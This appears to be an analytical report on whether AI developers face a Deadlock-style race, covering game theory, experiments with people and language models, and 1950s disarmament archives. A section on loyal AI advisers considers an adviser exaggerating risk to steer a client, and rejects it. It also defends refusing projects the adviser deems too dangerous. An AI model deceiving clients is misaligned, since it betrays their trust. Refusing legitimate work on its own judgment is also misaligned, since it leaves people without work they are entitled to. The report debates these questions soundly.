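Advice about rivals cannot change what a prisoner's dilemma player does in a single round, but it can change whether the player seeks a treaty. Suppose two developers both put the risk at 6%, and each wrongly believes that the other would never sign. Each would gain 1.64 if mutual restraint replaced mutual racing. If negotiating lowers a developer's payoff by 0.5, it should try only if it sees more than about a 30% chance of success. An adviser can raise its estimate above that level by revealing that the rival is also a reluctant racer. A developer that puts the risk at 2% would lose 2.12 from a treaty, so it would not open negotiations even if negotiating did not lower its payoff and was certain to succeed.

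The prisoner's dilemma treaty also has to remove the temptation to cheat, which is worth 4 to each side. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that, strictly speaking, a stag hunt treaty needs no enforcement, because neither side wants to cheat once it is sure of the other. The hard part of a stag hunt treaty is verification and assurance.

Repetition can sustain cooperation without an enforcer. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. According to the *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, John Nash commented on a draft of their report and described the strategy now called Grim, in which a player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. He noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end. With payoffs of T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, a player who cheats against Grim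 gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in each later round. Cheating brings no net gain if the chance of another round is at least 50%.

The same threat does not deter a Deadlock player. With the standard payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player who cheats gets 3 immediately and 2 in each round of punishment, compared with 1 a round for keeping the agreement. The rival cannot threaten anything worse, because its only other action is to restrain, which gives the racing player 3. A player who always races is therefore guaranteed at least 2 a round.

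A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff that the other players can force on it. The folk theorems, a family of results about repeated games, show that patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, but Rasmusen notes that the average payoffs must exceed the minimax level. Permanent mutual restraint meets this condition in the prisoner's dilemma, where it pays 2 and the minimax payoff is 1, but not in Deadlock, where it pays 1 and the minimax payoff is 2. More patience, better monitoring or a longer horizon makes no difference, because none of them raises R above P.

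Even in the prisoner's dilemma, repetition does not always give players a reason to cooperate. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first round. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* discusses this result as the Chainstore Paradox. A race that ends when somebody builds superintelligence may resemble such a game in its final stage, although the players would not know in advance when it would end.

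### A reluctant racer against an unconditional one

Suppose developer A estimates the risk at 2% and developer B estimates it at 20%. A has Deadlock payoffs and B has stag hunt payoffs. A can choose knowing only its own payoffs, but B needs to predict what A will do.

If q is B's estimate of the chance that A races, B's expected payoff is −19.6q from restraint and −10(1 − q) − 14.8q from racing. Restraint is better when q is below 10/14.8, or about 68%. In general, the threshold is (R − T)/[(R − T) + (P − S)]. B compares the 10 it would lose by racing if A restrains itself with the 4.8 it would save by racing if A races. The threshold rises with B's estimate of the risk.

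| B's estimate of the risk | Lost by racing if A restrains | Saved by racing if A races | B restrains if its q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2 | 5.28 | 27% |
| 15% | 5 | 5.1 | 50% |
| 20% | 10 | 4.8 | 68% |
| 30% | 20 | 4.2 | 83% |
| 50% | 40 | 3 | 93% |

A frightened developer can therefore hold back even if it has considerable suspicion that its rival is an unconditional racer, but not if it is certain. If an honest adviser convinces B that A is an unconditional racer, q goes to 1 and B races at every level of risk in the table. In this pairing, accurate news about a rival's preferences leads both developers to race instead of only one.

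Less reliable news may not change B's choice. Suppose B starts with q = 40% and hears from a source that predicts A's action correctly with probability a, whichever action it is. After a report that A will race, q rises to 0.4a/[0.4a + 0.6(1 − a)]. If the source is right 70% of the time, q rises to 61% and B still restrains, but if it is right 90% of the time, q rises to 86% and B races. The source has to be right at least about 76% of the time to change B's choice.

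Learning the truth helps B, which gets −14.8 by racing instead of −19.6 by restraining alone. In other games, more information can hurt the player who receives it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) describes a game in which the second mover is worse off with more information before moving, because her having it also changes how the game is played before her turn. B does not face that risk here, since A races whether or not B is well informed.

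B's knowledge of A's preferences hurts A, which gets 8 while B restrains but only 2.12 once B races too. An unconditional racer therefore has a reason to pretend to be a reluctant one, and B's adviser should discount A's friendly statements. But too much suspicion can also hurt B. If A were another stag hunt player who was ready to restrain, a false report that made B race would lower B's payoff by 10, or by 14.8 if A then raced in reply.

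### Advice about risk and about conflicting aims

Information about danger can be worth a lot to a Deadlock player, even though information about rivals is worth nothing. Suppose A's figure of 2% is an average of two possibilities, a 90% chance that the true risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 11%, and that its rival has offered a reliable treaty. Without further evidence, A refuses and expects a payoff of 2.12. If it could find out the true risk first, it would refuse at 1%, where mutual racing is worth 3.06, and sign at 11%, where mutual racing is worth −6.34. This would raise its expected payoff to about 2.75. A should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.63 in payoff for the research, purely for its own benefit.

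Oye calls this an "instructional" strategy, in which one party tries to change how another understands cause and effect, and therefore how it sees its interests. In his example, American negotiators at SALT I, the first talks on limiting strategic arms, tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction. The strategy depends on whether evidence can change beliefs about risk, which the surveys discussed later can partly test.

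An adviser can also show an actor that its plan works against its own goals. Some developers value winning because they expect to decide what the AI is used for, yet they plan full delegation, which would mean they no longer make those decisions. If delegation cuts the value of winning from 10 to 5, the payoffs at a risk of 2% become T = 3.1, R = 0, P = −0.33 and S = −3.76. The developer would still race, but it would now sign a treaty.

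Several recent arguments for slowing down appeal to the racer's own interests in this way. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good "even selfishly", and that people who see competitors racing find this hard to accept. Grace compares them to someone who sees chess champions playing hard and assumes it must be a tournament. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, summarises a paper by Roussel and colleagues (2026), which finds that racing to superintelligence is not always the dominant strategy and that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests under certain conditions. It leaves open whether those conditions currently hold. Such arguments can persuade an actor that has misjudged its payoffs to slow down, but an actor that has judged them correctly, given its aims, can accept the theory and keep racing.

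### Paying a rival to stop

A and B could also agree to mutual restraint without A changing its preferences or beliefs. Compared with mutual racing, mutual restraint lowers A's payoff by 2.12 and raises B's by 14.8. If payoffs are transferable, meaning that B can give A money or something else they value equally, any payment between 2.12 and 14.8 leaves both better off than mutual racing.

This range assumes that somebody enforces the deal. Otherwise A could take the payment and still race, gaining another 8. If B's only remedy is to withhold payment from a rival that races, B has to offer at least 8, which would still leave it 6.8 better off.

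B could instead pay in instalments and go back to racing if A broke the deal. Oye describes instalments as a way to reduce the temptation to cheat. For example, a sale of a billion barrels of oil for thirty billion dollars is safer as a series of deliveries and payments. The earlier B would notice A's cheating, the less A could gain from it, and the closer the necessary payment would be to 2.12.

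Both sides of a trade can gain from cooperating, but each is also tempted to cheat. The *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry illustrates this with Bill and Rose, who each own a cap that the other would prefer. Both gain from a swap, but each would gain more by getting the other's cap and keeping their own. Once B has offered to pay A for restraint, they are in a similar position. B would like A's restraint without paying for it, and A would like the payment without restraining itself.

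Payments also reward actors for pretending to be unconditional racers. A developer that puts the risk at 6% would sign a reliable treaty without payment, but it could claim to be in Deadlock and ask for 5. New firms might announce plans to race in the hope of being paid to stop. Some actors are also too expensive. One that puts the harm of a halt at 10 and the risk at 5% needs 9.3 to accept an enforced treaty. If the only penalty for cheating is losing the payment, it needs 15, which is slightly more than B would pay. An actor that supports AI succession on principle might refuse any sum.

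### Sanctions and liability

Governments can lower the payoff from racing instead of raising the payoff from restraint. In the table, A incurs a penalty whenever it races, and the risk is 2%.

| Penalty | T | R | P | S | Game, seen from A's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 2.12 | −3.76 | Deadlock |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | −1.88 | −3.76 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | −4.88 | −3.76 | Chicken |
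| 9 | −1 | 0 | −6.88 | −3.76 | Harmony |

A penalty above 2.12 makes A prefer mutual restraint, but A still races. Above 5.88, A restrains itself if its rival is sure to race, and above 8 it restrains itself whatever its rival does. Even the smallest of these penalties is useful, because A then wants a treaty and has a reason to pay attention to news about who else would sign one. These are expected penalties, so if regulators catch only one violation in four, the fine has to be four times as large.

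Some of the methods Oye lists for changing payoffs would not achieve this. Members of an alliance may station troops on a troubled frontier, and a firm may buy machinery that is useful only under a particular contract, so that they would lose more by breaking the agreement. This lowers T and makes a promise of restraint more believable. But a Deadlock player prefers P to R, so it does not want to make the promise.

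Sanctions on inputs such as chips face another difficulty, which Oye raised about Western limits on exports to the Soviet Union. A single supplier that ignores the limits can be enough to give the target a critical technology. Oye also warns that punishing defectors becomes harder as the number of players grows.

Liability penalizes harm rather than racing, so its deterrent effect depends on how likely the developer thinks harm is. For a lone builder to face an expected penalty of 9, a court would have to make it liable for 45 if it puts the risk at 20%, and for 450 if it puts the risk at 2%. Liability is therefore weakest against people who are in Deadlock because they think AI is safe. Compulsory insurance would partly correct this, since an insurer that believed the risk was 20% would charge at least 9 in advance for cover of 45, whatever the developer thought. Insurers would also collect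 this money before a disaster, whereas nobody could enforce liability after an extinction.

### How far a loyal adviser may go

An adviser loyal to a developer's aims can do all of this except impose the penalties. It can question the risk estimate, point out contradictions and look for trades, since each of these helps the developer get more of what it wants. A harder case is a developer that has its facts right but whose aims still lead to Deadlock. For example, a developer that regards an AI takeover as no loss (D = 0) may not be making any factual mistake.

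There is a good argument that an adviser should not challenge a client's goals. The client hired it to pursue those goals, and if it keeps arguing with them, it is substituting its own. The client may also stop trusting its factual advice, which was the part most likely to change the client's mind. If one AI system advised thousands of companies and officials, its opinions about what they should want could shift public policy without anyone having voted on them.

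On the other hand, people often hold aims that they would drop after hearing a good objection, and it is odd to call an adviser loyal for withholding it. Lawyers and doctors tell clients when a plan is unwise, and most clients expect them to. The matrix also leaves out everyone except the two racers. An adviser who would warn a client against dumping poison in a river has at least as much reason to warn them against gambling with other people's lives.

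The case for speaking is stronger, provided the adviser does so openly. It can say that it disagrees with the aim, give its reasons, and leave the decision to the client. It may also refuse to help with a project it thinks too dangerous, since refusing limits its service without deceiving the client. It may not distort the facts to get the result it prefers. Lying to a Deadlock client about rivals would be pointless, but exaggerating the risk could work very well, because the developer that puts the risk at 2% would become willing to sign a treaty if it believed the risk was about 4.3%. If clients suspected the adviser of exaggerating, they would discount its honest warnings too.

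An adviser to B, the reluctant racer, must also be honest. If B asks whether A would ever stop, and the true answer is no, a loyal adviser has to say so, even though B will probably then start to race. The adviser can add that A might stop for a payment of 8.

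## Controlled experiments on racing and delegation

A player whose dominant action is to race has no reason to change course when its rival does. Experimenters can test whether people behave this way by setting the payoffs and paying participants real money. Because the payoffs are assigned, the results show how people act when placed in a Deadlock. They can't show how many executives or officials already have Deadlock preferences.

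### A two-company race played for money

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published a test of this kind, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through the paid research website Prolific, and 340 finished. Each participant represented a company in a technological race against one randomly chosen opponent. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half.

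Unsafe also paid more in a single round, which was the Deadlock described earlier, with payoffs of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6 points. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a game lasted nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won a further 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

Choosing Unsafe risked a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Only winners and players who tied faced this risk. In the 60% group, someone who chose Unsafe every time and won had a 60% chance of leaving the race with nothing, while a loser kept the small payoffs from each round whatever they had chosen.

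Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's appetite for risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. In the final sample of 338 people, the 60% group chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time and the 90% group 56.4%, and gamble choices had no clear relation to play.

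After seeing these results, they added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this difference.) The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but the groups played months apart and came from different populations. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality and account for the pairing of players, the groups no longer differ significantly.

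In analyses that Domingos and Han had not planned in advance, the most robust predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. In one regression, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often if both companies had just chosen Safe, though this result was only narrowly statistically significant. Players who opened with Unsafe tended to choose it more later on. Most of the variation from round to round remained unexplained.

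The effect of the opponent's last move is weaker in the regression that Domingos and Han preregistered, where it just misses significance (p = 0.057). That regression gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. The experimenters matched strangers at random, so two opponents probably came to resemble each other mainly by playing together. The baseline may therefore absorb some of the influence the regression is meant to measure. The evidence that opponents influenced each other is stronger than the evidence that they responded to the last move in particular.

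### Why players might respond to a rival in Deadlock

Such responsiveness is odd if the game is Deadlock. In a single round, Unsafe earns a player 1.4 more than Safe whatever the opponent does, and it also moves the player closer to the finish. By the dominance proof in the previous section, a player who cared only about this comparison would always choose Unsafe.

The setback risk resolves much of the puzzle because it changes the payoffs for the whole race. In a race of average length, two companies that always choose Safe get 59 points each, made up of half the prize and 1 point a round. Two that always choose Unsafe get 68 each if they avoid a setback. If m is the maximum risk, their average is 68(1 − m), which falls below 59 once m passes about 13.2%. A company that always chooses Unsafe against a rival that always chooses Safe averages 121.6(1 − m), and the rival gets 5.4.

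| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game over the whole race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

In the two stag hunts, a player does best by matching the opponent, so it makes sense to watch what the opponent does. The table covers only players who stick to one action throughout, but real participants could switch actions, which gave them another reason to watch. Against an opponent who always chooses Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once, move half a step ahead and take the whole prize at very little risk. For this reason, Domingos and Han find that always choosing Safe is not part of any equilibrium once they add strategies that copy the opponent's last move.

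Only the 10% group played a race that was Deadlock overall, so its reaction to opponents matters most here. No table or regression in the paper or its supplement reports that reaction separately. The regressions pool the three groups and let the maximum risk affect only the general level of Unsafe play, not how players responded to opponents. It is therefore unknown whether people in the Deadlock race responded to their opponents at all, though researchers could test this with the public anonymised data.

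If the 10% group did respond, this would not necessarily contradict the dominance proof. The race was a Deadlock only for people who care about average payoffs, and only by a narrow margin. Mutual Safe play gave a certain 59 points, while mutual Unsafe play gave a 90% chance of 68 and a 10% chance of nothing, which averages 61.2. The difference is 2.2 points, or about 4 pence. Someone slightly cautious would prefer the certain 59, and for that person the race was a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier gambling task, the most common choice in this group was the only risk-free option. But gamble choices did not predict how people played the race, so caution may explain less than this suggests.

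Players who were well ahead also had little reason to prefer either action. For a player in the 10% group who is sure to win a nine-round race, one more Unsafe choice earns 1.4 points but adds 1.1 percentage points to the chance of losing almost 120 points, an average loss of about 1.3. Such a player could reasonably choose Safe while the opponent did the same, and switch to Unsafe when the opponent began to catch up.

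Another possibility is that participants cared about more than money. Some may have wanted to beat the other person, to treat them as they had been treated, or to avoid pressing a button marked "Unsafe". The 10% group chose Safe 36% of the time, although a player who wanted only the largest average payout would rarely do so. Domingos and Han also built a model in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population by imitation. With the standard settings, it predicts Unsafe play 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%. The model came close to participants' behavior only when they weakened the effect of payoffs on which strategies spread and added a lot of random switching.

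So the experiment is not evidence for or against the theory's claim that people in Deadlock should ignore a rival. It also differs from the AI races modelled earlier in who bears the risk. In the experiment, the loser escapes any setback, and at a maximum risk of 90% a player can do better by deliberately staying half a step behind. Coming second would not protect anyone from an AI catastrophe that harms everyone. Domingos and Han list their focus on private risk among the study's limitations.

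### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to AI language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Domingos and Han are co-authors, so the study extends their experiment and is not an independent check on it. The researchers tested seven models: two small OpenAI models, three Google Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played against a copy of itself.

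The table gives the share of Unsafe choices for the five models with published figures at each level of risk. Each model figure comes from only ten races. The human figures leave out the first round.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
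| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, where the whole race is a Deadlock, two of the Gemini models always raced and GPT-5-nano hardly ever did. Claude Opus 5's choices fit the whole-race payoffs most closely. It chose Unsafe on nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10% and on almost none when it was 90%. Its overall rate of 33% implies that it also rarely chose Unsafe at 60%. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time in the first five rounds.

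A model can return a valid move without understanding the game, so Pham and colleagues also tested comprehension. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 685 questions. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always looked up the payoffs for one round correctly. But it worked out the current state of the race from its history only 37% of the time and updated it correctly after a move 22% of the time, so it could play a whole race without correctly tracking who was ahead. It calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time.

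Qwen2.5-7B, however, is not one of the seven models in the main comparison and is much less capable than some of them. The audit is a good reason to test the others but does not show whether they understood the race. GPT-5-nano may have chosen Safe out of something like caution, or because it lost track of the payoffs.

Pham and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice and measured how much it relied on different facts about the race. The opponent's last move carried 48% of the weight for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, 43% for Claude Opus 5 and 4% for GPT-5-nano. The Opus figure is misleading because both copies of Opus chose according to the maximum risk. They seemed to respond to each other, but the opponent's last move only indicated which level of risk they were playing under. The regressions on human choices guard against this mistake by controlling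 for the level of risk.

The researchers also ran races with three, four and five companies, but only with the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. These results can't show whether extra competitors make racing more or less attractive, because the round payoffs and prompt length changed with the number of players.

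In other races, the prompt gave each company's executive a personality. One set of personas ranged from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious to the most risk-taking persona raised Unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own appetite for risk had made almost no difference. A language model's apparent preferences in this game may therefore come largely from its instructions, which makes such models a poor guide to how many real actors are in Deadlock.

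Another set of personas is closer to the subject of this report. In some prompts, the executive believed that rival firms do better through mutual restraint. In others, the executive believed that they gain only at each other's expense. Pham and colleagues describe these personas but report no results for them. Neither is a Deadlock persona, because neither executive thinks that both firms are better off when both race.

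*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a larger set of tests, has a similar gap. It presented 15 language models with 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. The researchers used GPT-5.1, one of the models they tested, to sort a catalogue of AI risks into six kinds of game, including the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. Deadlock was not one of the six, so GPT-5.1 could not have identified it, however common it is.

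Adding Deadlock would also give models full marks for racing, even if the race endangered everyone outside it. Cobben and colleagues count an action as socially beneficial if it leads to the highest total payoff for the players, and the models failed to choose such actions in 39% of cases. In the standard Deadlock matrix, that total is highest when both players race.

### Handing over decisions without a race

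In the delegation version of the game, the head of a company in Deadlock would let AI systems run the company even if no competitor did. Most experiments on delegation involve no race, so they can help show whether people want to hand over decisions for reasons other than competition. However, the decisions in these experiments are much smaller than those involved in running a company.

Many people want control for its own sake. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method for separating the value of making a decision from the value of its results. A large majority of their participants valued the right to decide beyond any practical benefit it brought them. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) ran experiments in France and Japan to find out why. They tested desires for independence from others, power and self-reliance, and only self-reliance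 had a significant effect. Somebody who wants to be self-reliant has as much reason to refuse help from a machine as from a human.

More recent studies find the same reluctance with AI. In *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025), participants could hand hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI agent or to another person. They delegated to both less than they should have, even after learning that both outperformed them. But they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the person, which suggests that dislike of giving up the decision mattered more than distrust of AI.

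In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of multi-party negotiations, 44% of participants preferred an AI that advised them and 19% preferred one that negotiated for them, although the negotiating AI produced the highest welfare gains. People who chose the adviser often said they wanted to stay in control, while others rejected AI help because they did not trust it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about everyday life and work, reports that people can also value the activity itself. Someone who enjoys planning a holiday loses that enjoyment when an agent plans it, however good the plan is.

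If the head of a company feels this way, her preferences may not be Deadlock. Suppose that, based on business results alone, her payoffs are T = 3, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0, where T and P are the outcomes in which AI systems run her company. If she also values keeping control by an amount v, both R and S increase by v. When v is between 1 and 2, she prefers people running both companies over AI systems running both, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. When v is more than 2, she keeps control whatever her competitor does. As AI systems get better at running companies, she would have to value control more for it to have the same effect.

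Some people delegate readily. TWI Kreuzlingen's *trust in interactions with ai systems*, a summary of work at a Swiss economics institute, describes an experiment in which people chose between lotteries. Most were happy from the start to let an algorithm pick the option with the highest average payout. Fewer trusted an algorithm that tried to predict what they would have chosen. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) reports three experiments with 841 participants on financial and romantic decisions. Both control and better results affected people's choices, and the importance of each depended on the setting. A company head could therefore be eager to delegate pricing but unwilling to delegate hiring.

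Pricing is also one of the few areas where experimenters have combined delegation with competition. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) found that participants in a competitive market delegated pricing to an algorithm between 45% and 86% of the time, and did so significantly more when they could override it. People who can override an algorithm do not always check it effectively, so these figures do not show how many would accept full delegation. They also do not show how much of the delegation was due to competition, which would require a comparison with sellers who had no rival.

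The larger difficulty in applying these experiments to companies is that most of them studied people giving up decisions they would otherwise have made themselves. A chief executive who automates a department gives up decisions her managers were making. She may feel she has more control afterwards, because the software follows her instructions and the managers did not always do so. The participants who preferred an AI agent to a human one were in a similar position. A desire for control could then push a company towards AI, at least until the systems began to make decisions the chief executive wanted to make herself.

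## Historical archives: arms races in which a side did not want an agreement

Oye advised analysts to consider Deadlock first. During negotiations, however, analysts usually have only public statements as evidence, and governments that don't want a treaty seldom say so. Archives that open decades later sometimes record what officials told one another. Historians can use these records to study whether those officials preferred an agreement to an arms race, a question that experiments with assigned payoffs cannot answer.

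### The disarmament talks of 1955

In the mid-1950s the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada discussed disarmament in a United Nations subcommittee. In June 1954 Britain and France proposed cutting conventional forces and abolishing nuclear weapons in stages. The Soviet Union had long demanded an unconditional nuclear ban, but on 30 September it accepted the Anglo-French plan as a basis for a treaty. On 10 May 1955 it adopted the troop ceilings the Western powers had suggested: 1 to 1.5 million each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. It offered to admit inspectors at ports, railway junctions and airfields.

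The United States did not take up the offer. At the Geneva summit in July, President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which each superpower would photograph the other's territory from the air. The plan included no weapons cuts, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed it as spying. In September the American delegation placed a reservation on all its earlier proposals, including the troop ceilings that the Soviet Union had just accepted.

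In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) finds that the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms by May 1955. He concludes from declassified American documents that the United States did not favor an agreement at the time, so the game was Deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, treats Open Skies as a failed attempt at cooperation, but Evangelista doubts that the American government was trying to cooperate.

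### What American officials told one another

The heads of the American armed services opposed the talks even before the Soviet Union made its main concessions. In a top-secret memorandum to the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) called it most unrealistic to expect any disarmament agreement that would not seriously harm American security. They recommended that the United States stop disarmament negotiations until the Soviet Union showed a basic change of attitude.

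*Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955* records an argument over a Defense Department paper, which held that no disarmament would serve American security for the foreseeable future. Gerard Smith, a State Department official, asked whether the committee supported the paper's idea of making a detailed plan that would be as unacceptable as possible to the Soviet Union. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, refused to support this and wanted a fair plan that both countries could accept. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, assumed that everyone wanted an honest effort, and General Loper, who had presented the paper, agreed.

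But Dulles had other reasons for continuing the talks. He doubted that the United States could work out a plan with a powerful country it did not trust, but he said that if it gave up, the world would suspect it of wanting to keep its nuclear superiority. Lewis Strauss, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, pointed out that the Soviet Union would take the blame for the lack of progress if it refused his agency's plan. A government can have these reasons for making an offer whether or not it hopes for a treaty.

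Much of the opposition came from a fear of cheating, which is not the same as Deadlock. Suppose an official thinks the Soviet Union would cheat with probability c while the United States kept its word. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs of T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the treaty is worth 2(1 − c) and an arms race is worth 1. The official should reject the treaty if c is above 50%, but would sign if inspectors could make cheating impossible. With Deadlock payoffs (P = 2 and R = 1), the treaty is worth 1 − c and an arms race is worth 2, so the official should reject the treaty even if cheating is impossible.

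Perfect inspection would remove some of the objections in the record but not others. The last row of the table comes from *When the Big Four Meet*, a New Republic article on the summit that describes critics outside the government.

| Objection | Would perfect inspection answer it? |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union breaks its agreements (Joint Chiefs, Wilson) | Yes |
| Nobody can account for all past production of nuclear material (Loper) | Yes, but perfect inspection was impossible |
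| American industry would lose its readiness to make arms, while a totalitarian state could rearm quickly (Deputy Secretary Anderson) | No |
| Equal limits on troops would give only a temporary balance (Loper) | No |
| Negotiation takes pressure off a government that ought to fall | No |

The Defense Department's position therefore mixed distrust with a preference for keeping its arms. Evangelista's evidence also includes a memorandum that Wilson sent to Eisenhower on 28 June 1955. Reagan administration officials refused to declassify much of it in 1982, and the government released it in full only in July 1989, at Evangelista's request. According to the State Department's document list, *Review of Basic Disarmament Policy*, an aide told Eisenhower what the memorandum contained on 29 June, the day before the National Security Council discussed disarmament.

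The evidence about Eisenhower himself is weaker. Part of a comment he made at the 30 June meeting was still secret when Evangelista wrote. In January, Dulles had recalled the president saying he would not insist on conventional cuts if the world could get rid of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower believed American industrial power would then deter a general war and help win one. Someone with this view prefers mutual nuclear restraint to a nuclear arms race. Wilson wanted to know whether Eisenhower still held that view now that the Soviet Union had a thermonuclear weapon.

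Harold Stassen, whom Eisenhower had appointed to review disarmament policy, presented a plan for a different kind of agreement sixteen days after the Soviet proposal, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). The United States would stop proposing to eliminate nuclear weapons and would keep its own. Both countries would level off their bombers, missiles and other means of delivery, and inspectors would watch for a surprise attack. Eisenhower agreed that a ban had little chance of removing the danger. This view had a technical basis, since the Soviets had conceded in their own proposal that a state could hide nuclear weapons from inspectors.

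If Stassen was sincere, at least one senior official wanted some form of mutual restraint. The documents support Evangelista's conclusion about the treaty under discussion in May 1955 better than they support the claim that the whole American government opposed every possible treaty. They are also mostly about the American side. If the Soviet Union meant its offer, the game was asymmetric Deadlock.

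### Reactions to a concession

A government that wants an agreement has reason to accept a rival's concession and negotiate over what is left, whereas a Deadlock player has reason to find a new objection. The United States put its own troop ceilings in doubt after the Soviet Union had accepted them. This is strong evidence for Evangelista's reading, because the only thing that had changed about the ceilings was that Moscow had accepted them.

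The Austrian State Treaty provides a second test. In their 1954 memorandum, the Joint Chiefs listed eight actions that would demonstrate a change in Soviet attitude, including a willingness to conclude just peace treaties with Germany and Austria. They added that even some of the eight could be enough. In January 1955 Loper also named an Austrian treaty as one way to judge Soviet intentions. The Soviet Union signed the treaty on 15 May 1955 and withdrew its troops from Austria. The Joint Chiefs still objected when Stassen proposed a new disarmament package in January 1956, according to the book chapter *The Illusion of Progress, 1956*.

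This evidence is weaker than it looks because the treaty met only half of one of the eight conditions, and the others included freeing Eastern Europe and removing the Iron Curtain. Such a demanding list may itself be a sign of Deadlock, since a government that wants no agreement can ask for things it knows it will not get. But the Joint Chiefs may have meant the list as a bargaining position. They wanted the West to press its demands while it still had nuclear superiority, which they expected to end between 1956 and 1959, and they spoke of eventually negotiating "enduring arrangements for co-existence". The New Republic describes other critics who wanted to wait because they thought Western strength was rising.

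Officials may also ignore a concession because they don't believe it. Bowen's doctoral dissertation studies how American policymakers judged Soviet signals of peaceful intent during the Cold War. According to the theory of costly signals, a state can make such a signal credible by making a sacrifice that only a sincere state would accept. Historians can therefore conclude little from a cold response without a record of how officials interpreted the concession. Officials who thought it was a trick might have changed their minds given better evidence, but those who thought it was genuine and still objected to a treaty were probably in Deadlock.

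In August 1955 the Soviet Union announced a cut of 640,000 troops, and American forces were shrinking too. An observer counting weapons or soldiers would have mistaken this for reciprocal restraint, but the nuclear arms race continued. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1955-1956* (Condit, 1998) explains that the Eisenhower administration was saving money by relying on nuclear retaliation.

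### Groups that gained from the race

The same policy gave parts of the American government a stake in nuclear weapons. A nuclear ban would have removed the basis of American strategy just as the budget for soldiers was falling. Admiral Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, supported the strategy enthusiastically. General Ridgway, the head of the Army, opposed the strategy and the cuts to his service, and Eisenhower did not reappoint him.

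Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observes that cooperation is especially hard if a military-industrial complex makes arms valuable for their own sake. Such a complex gains from mutual arming (P) and loses from mutual restraint (R), even if the country as a whole would prefer R. Evangelista similarly criticizes Tit-for-Tat, the strategy of starting with restraint and then copying the rival's last move, for treating each state as a single player and so ignoring domestic pressure to arm.

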